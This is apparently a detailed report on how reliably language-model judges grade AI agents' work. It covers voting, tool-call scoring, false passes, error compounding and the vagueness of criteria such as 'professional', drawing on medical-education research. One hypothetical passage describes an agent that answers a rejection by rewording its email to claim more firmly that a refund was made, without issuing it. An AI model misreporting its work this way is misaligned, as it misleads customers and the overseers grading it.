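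GPT-OSS-120B showed both effects. On about 80% of the coding criteria, it was right in most of its nine runs, and voting raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. On the rest it was usually wrong, and its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. The zero was guaranteed, because the same nine runs decided which criteria belonged to this group. Compared with a single vote, its overall score was 0.6 points higher with three votes and 3.6 points lower with nine.

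The amount of random error that voting can remove depends on the judge and the task. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, so voting could remove little random error there. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which tested judges on code patches, found that the same prompt produced the same verdict only 86 to 91 times out of 100, depending on the model.

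### Judging tool calls with and without a reference answer

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reference answer helps a judge. They created 3,808 artificial tool-use workflows, each with a user's request, a list of 8 to 19 tools and a correct sequence of two to five tool calls. They rewrote each request at three levels of difficulty by making it vaguer while keeping the correct calls the same. Five models then acted as agents and proposed tool calls, and six others or the same models judged them.

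The judges did not answer yes or no. They gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four aspects, namely the choice of tools, the names of the inputs, the order of the calls and how much of the request they covered. A program calculated its own scores by comparing the proposed calls with the correct ones. The judge's result, called alignment, is

alignment = 100% × (1 − average difference between the judge's scores and the program's).

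In one example, a user asked whether a $184.73 purchase was unusual. The agent had to run two separate checks and combine the results. It listed the checks in the opposite order from the reference, so the program scored it 0.33 for order. The judge scored it 1 because either check could come first. They agreed on the other three aspects, so the alignment was 83%, although the judge's answer was reasonable.

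On hard tasks without a reference answer, Verma and colleagues report that the six judges converged on an alignment of 77% to 82%, regardless of model size. They describe this as a ceiling set mainly by task difficulty. But the individual results vary more with the agent, and most are close to what a judge would get by giving everything full marks. That judge's alignment would equal the agent's average score from the program.

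| Agent whose hard-task output the judges scored | Full marks for everything | The six judges |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0% to 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4% to 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9% to 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1% to 81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3% to 84.6% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, then, no judge did appreciably better than giving every plan full marks would have. This is partly because the prompt made full marks the default when there was no reference. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, average alignment rose by at most one point for the three agents with the highest alignment, but by 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.6 for SmolLM3-3B. The band is better evidence of these judges' difficulty in telling good plans from bad ones than of a natural limit at 82%.

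Adding the correct calls to the prompt improved the alignment of QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but over all difficulty levels it lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9.

Another test suggests that Gemini was barely using the reference's content. On hard tasks with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, Gemini's alignment was 84.6% with no reference and 78.9% with the correct reference. When Verma and colleagues replaced the correct reference with one from a different task, alignment was still 78.9%.

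In one case, an agent handling a question about an overspent cloud budget made a first tool call that needed a forecast no earlier step had produced. Gemini identified the problem when it graded without the reference, but when given the reference, it gave full marks for order on the grounds that the calls were independent.

How the prompt organised the scoring could matter more. A rubric that made Qwen3-32B score the four aspects separately raised its alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt, but this was tested with only one judge and one agent, and with the reference answer in the prompt. When QwQ-32B judged SmolLM3-3B, the rubric raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. Letting QwQ-32B reason at length before scoring changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points.

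The program is also an imperfect standard. One human annotator checked its scores on 120 hard tasks and agreed with 92.7% of them overall, but with only 82.5% of the scores for input names. Most of the disagreements over input names arose because the program penalised extra inputs that the tool allowed. When the annotator's corrections replaced the program's scores, QwQ-32B dropped from first place among the judges to fourth.

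### Results with newer judges

Newer models have not made judges reliably more accurate. Dücker and colleagues built a dataset of 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks, in which agents produced spreadsheets, presentations and documents. Two bankers labelled each criterion, agreeing on 92.1% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements. Four judging methods, all using Gemini 3 Flash, got between 9.2% and 18.5% of the criteria wrong. The method with the lowest error rate was Gandalf, whose developers ran the comparison.

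The main measure was an F1 score for spotting unmet criteria, which combines the share of the judge's "no" verdicts that are correct with its true-fail rate. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf had an F1 score of 0.864 and an error rate of 9.2%. Together, these figures imply a true-pass rate of about 93% and a true-fail rate of about 87%, or a balanced accuracy of roughly 90%. This is close to the best result on RuVerBench's coding transcripts.

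Changing the model made a modest difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash raised Gandalf's score to 0.895 in a single run. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the score was only 0.849, lower than the 0.892 with the older GPT-5.4.

The type of criterion made a larger difference. Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of the criteria that required a figure to match its source and on 16.1% of those about visual presentation. Tracing a value from one file or sheet to another was also hard, with error rates of 14.1% to 28.8% across the four methods.

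Judges are wrong much more often when they have to decide whether a code patch works. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* compared judges' verdicts with the results of running the code, using patches that eight coding agents wrote for the same 250 software issues. GPT-6 Sol passed between 9.4% and 57.6% of the patches that failed when run, depending on which agent wrote them. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed between 23.0% and 81.8%.

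The false-pass rate tended to be higher for agents that solved more of the issues, probably because a more capable agent's failed patches look more like working ones. If so, the same judge may miss a growing share of failures as a company improves its agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that a judge's error rate on one agent does not necessarily hold for another.

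Judges of agents that operate a computer also lean towards false passes. In *OSReward* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 90% accuracy, but 88% of the judge errors in its error analysis were false passes. On runs longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, because the last five screenshots were not enough to confirm that the agent had completed the whole task.

### How small errors compound

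An error rate of 5% on one criterion sounds tolerable, but it adds up when a task has many criteria and the work must meet all of them. Assuming that the judge's errors on different criteria are independent,

chance that faultless work passes = (true-pass rate)ⁿ,

where n is the number of criteria.

| Criteria in the rubric | True-pass rate of 95% | True-pass rate of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
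| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 12 | 54% | 89% |
| 104 | 0.5% | 35% |

Suppose the support agent's rubric grows to 12 criteria, covering the refund, the eligibility check, the wording of the message and so on. With a true-pass rate of 95%, the judge rejects almost half of the faultless cases. The last row uses the median number of criteria in the banking tasks, where even a 99% true-pass rate would reject about two thirds of faultless work if every criterion had to pass. (That benchmark weights its criteria instead.)

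Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) checked this kind of calculation in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, using reports about the security of invented cloud systems. They multiplied the criteria's separate pass rates on correct reports, and the product came within two points of the actual pass rate for 12 versions of the rubric. This is only weak evidence that errors are independent, because each system had just three correct reports, and a criterion that passes all three or fails all three makes the product exact either way.

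They also found the effect in answers and summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. With three criteria, the judge passed 77.5% of the faithful responses and caught 92.5% of the unfaithful ones. With ten, it passed 41.2% and caught 95.0%. Some of the added criteria were stricter than the human labels, so random error doesn't explain the whole drop in faithful responses passed.

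Allowing one "no" reduces false fails. In the security task, it raised the pass rate for correct reports under one model-written rubric from 5.6% to 69.4%. In the 12-criterion example, it would raise the pass rate for faultless work from 54% to 88%.

But allowing one "no" would also let through much more faulty work. Suppose the refund is missing, the other 11 criteria are met, and the judge has a 30% chance of wrongly passing the refund. If every criterion must pass, the faulty work has a 0.95¹¹ × 0.30, or about 17%, chance of passing. If one "no" is allowed, that chance rises to about 67%. A company could avoid most of this increase by always requiring the refund and allowing one "no" only among the other criteria.

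Repeated grading, as in Anthropic's Outcomes loop, gives faulty work more chances to pass. If the agent never fixes the refund and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one pass in five rounds is 1 − (1 − 0.17)⁵, or about 61%. The chance would be 43% with Outcomes' default limit of three rounds and 98% with the maximum of twenty.

These figures are only a guide, because real errors are correlated. The same judge reads much the same work in every round and often repeats its mistakes, as GPT-5 mini's 97.2% agreement with itself suggests. Suppose the judge always passes the missing refund in 30% of cases and never passes it in the other 70%, while its errors on the other criteria remain random. The chance of a pass within five rounds is then about 30% instead of 61%. If the judge's verdicts never change, the chance stays at 17%.

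Errors can also cluster within one round. A judge that overlooks the payment tool's error may then give wrong answers on the refund, the accuracy of the message and the eligibility check. If false fails cluster on the same pieces of work, more than 54% of faultless work passes, rising to 95% if they always occur together.

Several judges from one company may not be very independent of each other either. Asgari and colleagues regraded their reports with three Claude models, and the per-criterion answers matched in 97% to 98% of cases.

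Later verdicts can become less predictable when the agent revises its work. If the judge rejects the case because the refund is missing, the agent may issue the refund, or it may only rewrite the message to state more firmly that the customer has her money. The rewrite doesn't change the payment record, but a judge that relies partly on the message may now answer yes.

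## Why does a criterion such as "professional" have no settled yes-or-no answer?

RuVerBench could measure how often judges are right because Peng and colleagues first removed the criteria that people might read in different ways. Companies still grade agents on such criteria. Suppose the support agent has refunded the $42 and sends the customer this email:

> Hi Anna! So sorry your order never turned up. I've refunded the $42, and you should see it in your account by Friday. Thanks for being so patient with us :)

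Everything in the email is true. The company asks three experienced people whether it is professional.

A complaints manager from a bank answers no, because the company charged Anna for something she never received and he thinks the emoticon makes light of that. The head of support at an online clothes shop answers yes, because the email apologises, names the amount and gives a date, so Anna has no reason to write again. An editor who drafts customer emails for several companies won't answer until she has seen this company's style guide. One of her clients wants first names and a friendly tone, and another forbids emoticons.

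None of them has misread the email or missed anything in it, so rereading it more carefully would not show which of them is right.

### Four faults in one word

"Professional" can mean formal, courteous, or competent by the standards of the trade. The bank manager judged how formal the email was and the head of support judged how competently it dealt with the problem, so they were answering different questions.

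"Professional" also has no fixed threshold. Suppose the reviewers agree to judge only formality. "Dear Ms Novak, we have refunded $42 to your account" is formal, and "yo, sorted ur cash" is not. Anna's email falls between them, and the meaning of "formal" doesn't determine how many exclamation marks are too many.

The criterion "professional" also contains no rule for weighing one quality against another. Anna's email is clear and warm but informal. Another email might be formal but omit when the money will arrive. To give each a single verdict, a reviewer has to decide how much informality a clear answer can make up for.

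Finally, the standard depends on facts that the email doesn't contain, such as the company's house style, its earlier messages to Anna, and whether she wrote a formal letter of complaint or opened with "hey guys". The editor withheld her verdict for this reason.

Philosophers call a word with several meanings ambiguous and a word without a fixed threshold vague. (In everyday use, "vague" would cover all four faults.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* (2002), most philosophers agree that borderline cases make a word vague. A reviewer has to choose a meaning for an ambiguous word, but can know what a vague word means and still be unable to tell whether it covers a borderline case.

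A word can be both ambiguous and vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) shows this with "harmful". The word might refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even after someone settles on emotional harm, in some cases nobody can say whether the harm is enough to count. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, since one vague expression corresponds to many more precise ones. Keeping the two apart is still useful for grading because they need different remedies.

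| Fault | Would a definition cure it? | Would an example? | Would more context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several meanings | Yes, by naming the intended meaning | Not reliably, because a model email may be formal, courteous and competent all at once | Sometimes, if it shows which meaning the company had in mind |
| No fixed threshold | Seldom, because "formal" and "courteous" have borderline cases too | Partly, if one email just passes and another just fails | Only if it contains a rule, such as a ban on emoticons |
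| Qualities without weights | Only if it says how to combine them | For trade-offs like the one in the example | Rarely |
| Missing facts | No | Only if the example comes from the same company and a similar case | Yes |

More context can settle some borderline cases but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction. In most borderline cases, people can't find the answer with the means they are using, but could with a different one. In absolute borderline cases, such as the maximum height of a short man, the question is impossible to answer. The editor's doubt is of the first kind, because she can check the style guide. But if the guide says only "be friendly but professional", it won't settle her doubt.

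### What "accuracy" means without a correct answer

A judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are correct. The company can check a verdict on the refund against the payment system. But competent reviewers may reasonably disagree about whether Anna's email is professional, so there is no correct verdict to compare with, and the judge's accuracy is undefined. The company can measure only how often the judge agrees with a particular group of people, and the figure is meaningless unless the company names that group.

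Some philosophers would object that a correct verdict does exist. According to the epistemic theory, which Mahtani (2018) lists in *Vagueness* among the most popular accounts, a word like "formal" has a sharp threshold that nobody can discover. If they are right, the judge does have an accuracy, but nobody could calculate it without knowing the correct labels for the borderline emails. The company could still measure only agreement.

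The choice of group can change a judge's score completely. Suppose ten support managers grade 100 emails like Anna's, and on every email six answer yes and four answer no. If the company uses the majority verdict as the human label, all 100 labels are "yes", and a judge that passes every email appears to be 100% accurate. But it agrees with the managers' individual verdicts 60% of the time, and no judge could do better. If the company had instead asked ten bank managers, and two had answered yes and eight no on every email, the same judge would have scored 0%.

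Real groups of reviewers also differ, though not as much. In *Adaptation of the professionalism mini-evaluation exercise instrument into Turkish*, several kinds of colleague rated junior doctors' professionalism, and the doctors' peers gave higher scores than the other raters.

The same person may also judge a borderline case differently at different times. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that people asked whether an elevator is a vehicle disagreed with one another and were inconsistent in their own answers. If a judge passes Anna's email in one run and fails it in the next, the email may therefore be a borderline case. Taking the majority of nine runs would then make the verdict steadier but not more accurate, because a borderline case has no correct answer.

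Many emails are clearly professional or clearly unprofessional. If the agent had insulted Anna, the email would be unprofessional on any reading. Wilkinson, Wade and Knock (2009), in *A Blueprint to Assess Professionalism*, observe that definitions of professionalism in medicine vary widely, but that most people agree when it is missing. A judge can be plainly right or wrong about the clear cases, and a company that mixes them with the borderline ones gets a single figure that is hard to interpret.

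### How a verdict hides the judge's choice of meaning

To say whether Anna's email is "professional", a judge that has to answer yes or no must choose one interpretation of the word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a term has several legitimate interpretations and the model applies one without giving the people who receive the answer a chance to discuss the choice. The verdict then looks like a fact about the email, although it also depends on how the model interpreted "professional".

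One example is the rubric OpenAI published for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. It is detailed, but it relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people from different political traditions understand differently. Defining those terms would reduce the ambiguity, but the judge would still have to place borderline cases on one side of the line or the other.

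They describe three resulting losses. Control over the word's meaning passes from the company to the model and its developer. A borderline case receives a "yes" or a "no", so nobody learns that it was borderline. And the people who would have argued about it, and perhaps improved the criterion, no longer have a reason to.

Suppose the judge fails 15% of the support agent's emails on "professional". The company's manager can't tell from this figure whether the agent is rude to customers or just uses a lot of exclamation marks, which call for very different responses. This makes the figure harder to interpret than the 2% reported for missing refunds, though the two look like the same kind of measurement when she sees them side by side.

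Agreement between judges would not give a vague criterion a settled answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which several models applied principles written by Anthropic and often reached different verdicts. The experimenters wanted to refine the principles or constrain the models until the differences disappeared. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see the differences as a sign that reasonable people read the principles differently. They argue that agreement among all the models might have been worse, because it would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

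Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often ambiguity collapse happens or how much harm it does. They also accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful. If the company would be equally happy with a formal email or a friendly one, it loses little when the judge chooses for it.

A verdict is also more informative when the judge gives its reasons, as the grader in Anthropic's Outcomes does. If the judge answers "No, because the emoticon is too informal", the manager can see which meaning of "professional" it applied. She learns less from a "yes" with the explanation "polite and clear", because the judge may have found the level of formality acceptable or may never have considered it.

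### Don't human reviewers do the same?

The bank manager also chose one meaning of "professional" without saying so. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions do this all the time, but think language models differ in three ways. A model is cheap and always available, so any tendency in how it interprets a word affects a great many cases. People may also be more inclined to treat its polished answer as final, whereas they would think over a colleague's. And when institutions such as courts settle what a word means, they usually follow a recognised procedure, give reasons under somebody's name and let others challenge them.

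The point about scale applies to grading. If 50 support managers each interpret "professional" differently, their differences partly cancel out in the average, but a single judge applies the same leaning to every email. The other two points depend more on how the company organises its grading than on whether the reviewer is human.

Human reviewers can ask what a criterion means, as the editor did. The College of Family Physicians of Canada (2010) requires assessors to discuss any initial judgment of unprofessional behaviour before it stands. A model that may answer only yes or no has no equivalent step, but its developer could also let it answer "cannot tell" and have it name the missing information. A contractor who labels 500 emails from a one-line instruction often has nobody to ask either, so their interpretation is as hidden as the model's.

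A panel of people can also reveal a borderline case by disagreeing, as the three reviewers did over Anna's email. The company can see this only if it keeps the separate verdicts, because a majority label hides the split. Running one model several times is a poor substitute for a panel, since the runs will probably interpret "professional" the same way.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a better substitute, from the content moderation specialist Dave Wilner. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who wrote the policy, who can then see that its wording needs work. Differences between the verdicts thus serve somewhat like disagreement among a panel's members. The method would miss a borderline case if the model interpreted all the paraphrases the same way.

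### How medical schools have tried to assess professionalism

Medical schools have spent decades trying to judge consistently whether their students behave professionally. For *Basing the Evaluation of Professionalism on Observable Behaviors* (2004), researchers showed 30 teachers five videotaped scenarios, each with a student in a professionally difficult situation. The teachers agreed on little about what the student should do, and they applied principles such as honesty inconsistently, both from one teacher to another and across a single teacher's answers. They could interpret similar behaviour, such as lying, as either professional or unprofessional.

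The Professionalism Mini-Evaluation Exercise, or P-MEX, was an attempt to replace the word with things an assessor can observe. Cruess, McIlroy and colleagues (2006), in *The Professionalism Mini-Evaluation Exercise*, began with a workshop at McGill University in Canada, where 92 teachers and junior doctors listed 142 behaviours. The researchers reduced these to 24. An assessor watches a student at work and rates each behaviour from 1 (unacceptable) to 4 (exceeded expectations), or marks it as not observed. The behaviours fall into four groups:

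- relations with patients, such as "listened actively to patient"
- reflection, such as "admitted errors/omissions"
- time management, such as "was on time"
- relations with colleagues and the health system, such as "avoided derogatory language".

Some of these are much easier to check than "professional". Two assessors who know when the ward round began will seldom disagree about whether the student was on time. But three of the 24 items contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", as in "maintained appropriate appearance", and these are about as hard to judge as "professional". The form also doesn't define the "expectations" that a student must meet.

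A list of behaviours has problems too. In a trial with 211 forms on 74 students, assessors left an average of six items blank or marked them as not applicable. At least 40% of the forms had no rating for "admitted errors/omissions", for example. The overall score is the plain average of the items, so punctuality counts as much as patient confidentiality. In *The professionalism of psychiatry registrars as perceived by patients*, raters in South Africa also chose and ranked the three items that mattered most to them, information the average doesn't contain.

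### How many ratings a stable score needs

One completed form provides little information about a doctor. Researchers measure how reliable the scores are with a reliability coefficient from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the people being rated, rather than from the occasion or assessor. Cruess and colleagues estimated that reaching 0.80 would take 10 to 12 forms per student, though they thought eight might be precise enough for some purposes.

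In *Validity, reliability and acceptability of Professionalism Mini-Evaluation Exercise (P-MEX) for emergency medicine*, Amirhajlou, Bidari and colleagues (2019) found that even more forms were needed in four Iranian hospitals, where 22 senior doctors completed 383 forms on 90 junior doctors. Fourteen forms per junior doctor gave a reliability of 0.81, and four gave 0.55. The average junior doctor received only about four.

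These figures follow a standard formula for averages:

reliability of n forms = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of a single form. The Iranian results fit an r of about 0.23. More than three quarters of the variation between single forms therefore came from something other than lasting differences between the doctors.

The numbers don't apply directly to a judge, because a doctor's score averages many encounters and usually several assessors, while Anna's email is one piece of work. Running the same judge on it 14 times would not be like collecting 14 forms, since the work and the reviewer would stay the same.

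A stable average also doesn't mean that the assessors share a definition. If half of them reward formality and half reward warmth, the average will still be stable given enough ratings, but it will combine two different standards.

### What critics think the lists leave out

The Iranian assessors' feedback to the junior doctors mentioned self-confidence, motivation and not being irritable or defensive, none of which is among the 24 items on the P-MEX form. Even with the form, about three quarters of the junior doctors thought that an assessor's earlier opinion of them affected their scores. Amirhajlou and colleagues consider the P-MEX reliable and valid with some changes, but they warn that relying on it alone could draw attention away from what lies behind the behaviour, including the doctor's developing sense of professional identity.

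Others make the same objection more strongly. *Basing the Evaluation of Professionalism on Observable Behaviors* concludes that assessors need to consider a student's reasoning and motives. Ginsburg argues in *Duty hours as viewed through a professionalism lens* that too much emphasis on behaviour can mislead, partly because people judge the same act differently in different situations. For example, the emoticon in Anna's email might be fine in reply to a cheerful customer but offensive to someone who couldn't pay her rent because of the charge.

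McLachlan, Finn and Macnaughton went further than the P-MEX in *The Conscientiousness Index* by removing the assessor's opinion altogether. They scored medical students in their first two years on objective records such as attendance and submission of required work. The scores correlated with subjective views of the students' professionalism, so the records capture part of what people mean by the word. But scores that correlate with those views across a whole year group can still be wrong about many individual students.

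People can agree that a student skipped a lecture and still disagree about whether that was unprofessional. *Investigating US medical students' motivation to respond to lapses in professionalism* is based on interviews with 18 students from 17 medical schools. The students generally agreed with their school's definition of professionalism but sometimes disagreed with the attendance rules the school had derived from it. One complained that the school treated students as unprofessional for skipping lectures to study on their own.

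No single instrument has settled whether a doctor is professional. Wilkinson and colleagues divided professionalism into five areas, from ethical practice to reliability, and matched them with the available assessment methods. They found that a school would need several methods, because a doctor can be excellent in one area and poor in another. Even then, they wrote, professionalism is more than the sum of its parts, so somebody still has to judge it as a whole.

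An international working group on professionalism gave up on finding a single definition and decided it would be more useful to map the different ways people understand the word (Hodges, Paul and Ginsburg, 2019, *Assessment of professionalism*). The group still recommended concrete definitions for teaching and for assessments that a school may have to defend, but it cautioned that every method highlights some aspects of professionalism and draws attention away from others.

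The research has mostly missed patients' views. Among the articles that Hodges and colleagues reviewed, 34 compared professionalism across languages and cultures, but only two dealt with what patients think. The company left the same gap when it graded the refund email, because it asked three experts and a language model whether the message was professional but didn't ask Anna.

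## What happens when judges apply subjective criteria?

The company could ask more people about Anna's email, including Anna, and compare their answers with the judge's. But that takes time, so developers often run the judge again, or run a second judge, and treat matching verdicts as a sign that the judge works. These checks measure different things:

- **Self-consistency** is how often one judge gives the same verdict on the same email, either in a second run or after someone rewords the email without changing its meaning.
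- **Agreement among judges** is how often different models give the same verdict.
- **Agreement with people** is how often a judge's verdict matches the human label.

Only agreement with people requires human labels, and neither self-consistency nor agreement between models can replace it. Suppose a judge fails every email that contains an exclamation mark. The judge is perfectly self-consistent, and if two other models learned the same habit from similar training text, all three agree on every email. Yet exclamation marks may not bother Anna, the company's other customers or the head of support.

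Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement because it sets a minimum on their average error rate. When two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on an email, one of them must differ from the human label. If they disagree on 20% of emails, their average error rate is at least 10%. The same holds for two runs of one judge. Two judges that always agree could have any error rate from 0% to 100%.

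### Judges that agree with themselves but not with each other

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent judges were with themselves and with each other. GPT-4o mini answered 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas, such as credit scores and visas, and 56 requests about violence, crime and other obvious harm. Six judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it was safe and whether it contained warnings. To test self-consistency, the researchers translated everything into five languages and had a model reword each piece of advice in ten ways.

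They report Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like Cohen's kappa but works with more than two raters.

GPT-4o mini gave the same safety verdict on every response in every language. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched across languages 80% of the time, with an alpha of 0.58. But Haiku rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated areas, a standard the other judges did not apply. The six judges' agreement on the safety of the English advice was no better than chance.

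| Question about the response (in English) | Alpha among judges, advice | Alpha among judges, obvious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Does it contain warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that judges agree more on criteria with visible signs in the text, such as a refusal, than on criteria that need interpretation. The table only partly supports this, because the judges barely agreed on whether the advice contained a warning, which is also visible in the text. The type of material also mattered. GPT-4o mini mostly refused the requests about obvious harm or answered them with standard disclaimers, which left the judges less to interpret.

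Raw agreement would have hidden much of this. The judges' verdicts on the safety of the advice matched 74% of the time, but most of the judges answered yes so often that many of those matches would be expected by chance.

The researchers also read some of the explanations that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave in English and Hindi. The judge sometimes applied "explanation" to the reasoning behind an answer and sometimes to the evidence for it. In one case, it rated the Hindi translation of a response unsafe because the translation had no warnings, but passed the English original, which also had none.

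Some of the changed verdicts on the reworded advice may have been reasonable, though, because the ten rewordings included a more confident version and a more cautious one, and a sentence full of "may" and "appears" arguably contains more of a warning. The study shows that the judges can't all be right about the advice, but without human labels it can't show whether Haiku or the more permissive judges were closer to what people think.

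### Which criteria divide two judges?

The results so far might suggest that judges would agree more often if the criteria were more precise. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for grading with rubrics, provides a rough test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded the reports of three research agents on 65 questions about AI research. The rubrics had 931 criteria, which gives 2,793 pairs of verdicts across the three agents. The judges disagreed on 600 of them, or 21.5%.

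Rao and Callison-Burch then sorted the criteria by keywords in their wording. A criterion could belong to several groups.

| Type of criterion | Pairs of verdicts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold or quantity | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Mentions something | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| Explains something | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Compares things | 597 | 19.8% |
| Lists things | 27 | 14.8% |
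| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |

The judges disagreed most on numerical criteria, which look the most precise. They disagreed least on depth, although a phrase like "in depth" doesn't specify how deep a report must go. Their disagreement on critical analysis was expected, since two readers can easily differ on whether a report has properly assessed a method's weaknesses.

The numerical group has only 30 pairs, drawn from ten criteria each applied to three reports, so a single badly written criterion could account for several of the 11 disagreements. Even so, the group is some evidence that precise wording doesn't guarantee agreement, because a precise criterion can still be hard to apply. To check "the company sent the refund within 24 hours of the complaint", for example, a judge has to find two times in a long transcript, notice whether they are in the same time zone, and subtract one from the other.

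The low figure for depth may not mean much either. If nearly all the reports were long and both judges almost always answered yes, they would often agree by chance, and the breakdown by type doesn't correct for chance agreement.

In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini answered yes and Claude answered no. As a result, OpenAI's research agent scored 0.77 with one judge and 0.62 with the other. Both judges ranked the three agents in the same order overall, but they agreed on the full ranking for only 15 of the 65 individual questions. They agreed less about the best agent (a kappa of 0.40) than about the weakest (0.65), perhaps because it is easier to see that a poor report has left something out.

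By the calculation above, a disagreement rate of 21.5% means the two judges were wrong on at least 10.7% of the criteria on average. Without human labels, we can't tell how the errors are divided between them. Gemini might be too lenient, Claude might be too strict, or both.

### When judges agree with each other more than with people

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) directly compared agreement among model judges with agreement among people. Three people and five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, each scored 1,182 chatbot answers to questions about health, money and everyday life, in eight Indian languages. They scored every answer on task quality, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented content). Task quality depends on requirements that a reader can verify, but the researchers treat the other two criteria as subjective.

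The table gives the average correlation between two sets of scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

| Criterion | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

On the two subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other as much as the people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level that people reached with each other, compared with 88% on task quality. A company that looked only at the judges' agreement with each other, in the first column, might wrongly conclude that they were as good as a human panel.

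Every figure in the table compares one rater with one other. This matters because an average of three people's scores is steadier than one person's, so it is easier for a judge to agree with. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges with the three-person average on task quality, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.52. Comparing that with the 0.47 between two people would have made the judges look better than human raters when they were slightly worse.

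The contrast between factual and subjective criteria is less certain than the numbers suggest, because it depends on a single verifiable criterion. "Hallucinations" was also counted as subjective, although whether an answer invents a fact is hardly a matter of taste. People may have disagreed about it because the facts were hard to check. The gap also varied by language, and was large in Bengali but almost absent in Telugu.

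The judges agreed with people even less on a second set of answers, about community health. Their average correlation was 0.18 with each other and 0.09 with the human scores. But this dataset merges its human annotators into one set of scores, so we can't tell how well people would have agreed with one another. The judges may have missed what the annotators cared about, or the annotators' scores may have been very noisy.

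### Why adding judges helps less than expected

Like repeated votes from one judge, averaging several judges cancels random mistakes but keeps the ones they share. For judges that are equally good and equally similar to each other,

correlation of the average with people = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × s)),

where k is the number of judges, r is one judge's correlation with people, and s is the correlation between two judges. As k grows, this approaches r / √s. If r is 0.25 and s is 0.36, even an unlimited number of judges reaches only 0.42. If the judges agreed with each other more, with s at 0.81, the limit would fall to 0.28. So for a given r, closer agreement among judges makes a panel of them less useful.

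Mukherjee and colleagues found much the same when they tested every combination of their five judges. They correlated each combination's scores with the average of two people's scores, then did the same for a third person's scores. On task quality, two judges were enough to correlate better than the third person did. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation averaged 0.25 for a single judge and was 0.38 for all five together, compared with 0.43 for the third person. They estimate that adding more judges of this kind would never quite match the third person's correlation.

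The estimate comes from only five judges, and the remaining gap is small, especially for hallucinations. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the people, because it sets a panel of judges against one person. Averaging clearly helped, but it mainly brought the scores closer to what the judges had in common.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for shared mistakes in newer models. They compared three language-model judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. Jev works so differently from the other three that it might make different mistakes.

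The three language models judged 84 cases in which Jev was confident but its answer differed from the human label. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have.

Most of these criteria had several ordered levels, such as a score from 1 to 5 for an essay's grammar. On all seven datasets of this kind, the four judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Six of the datasets also have several human raters, so the judges can be compared with people. The figures below use a version of kappa that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

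| Material | Judges with each other | Judges with the human label | One person with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by learners of English | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Chat replies in a given persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Chat replies about a given topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Long answers to everyday questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
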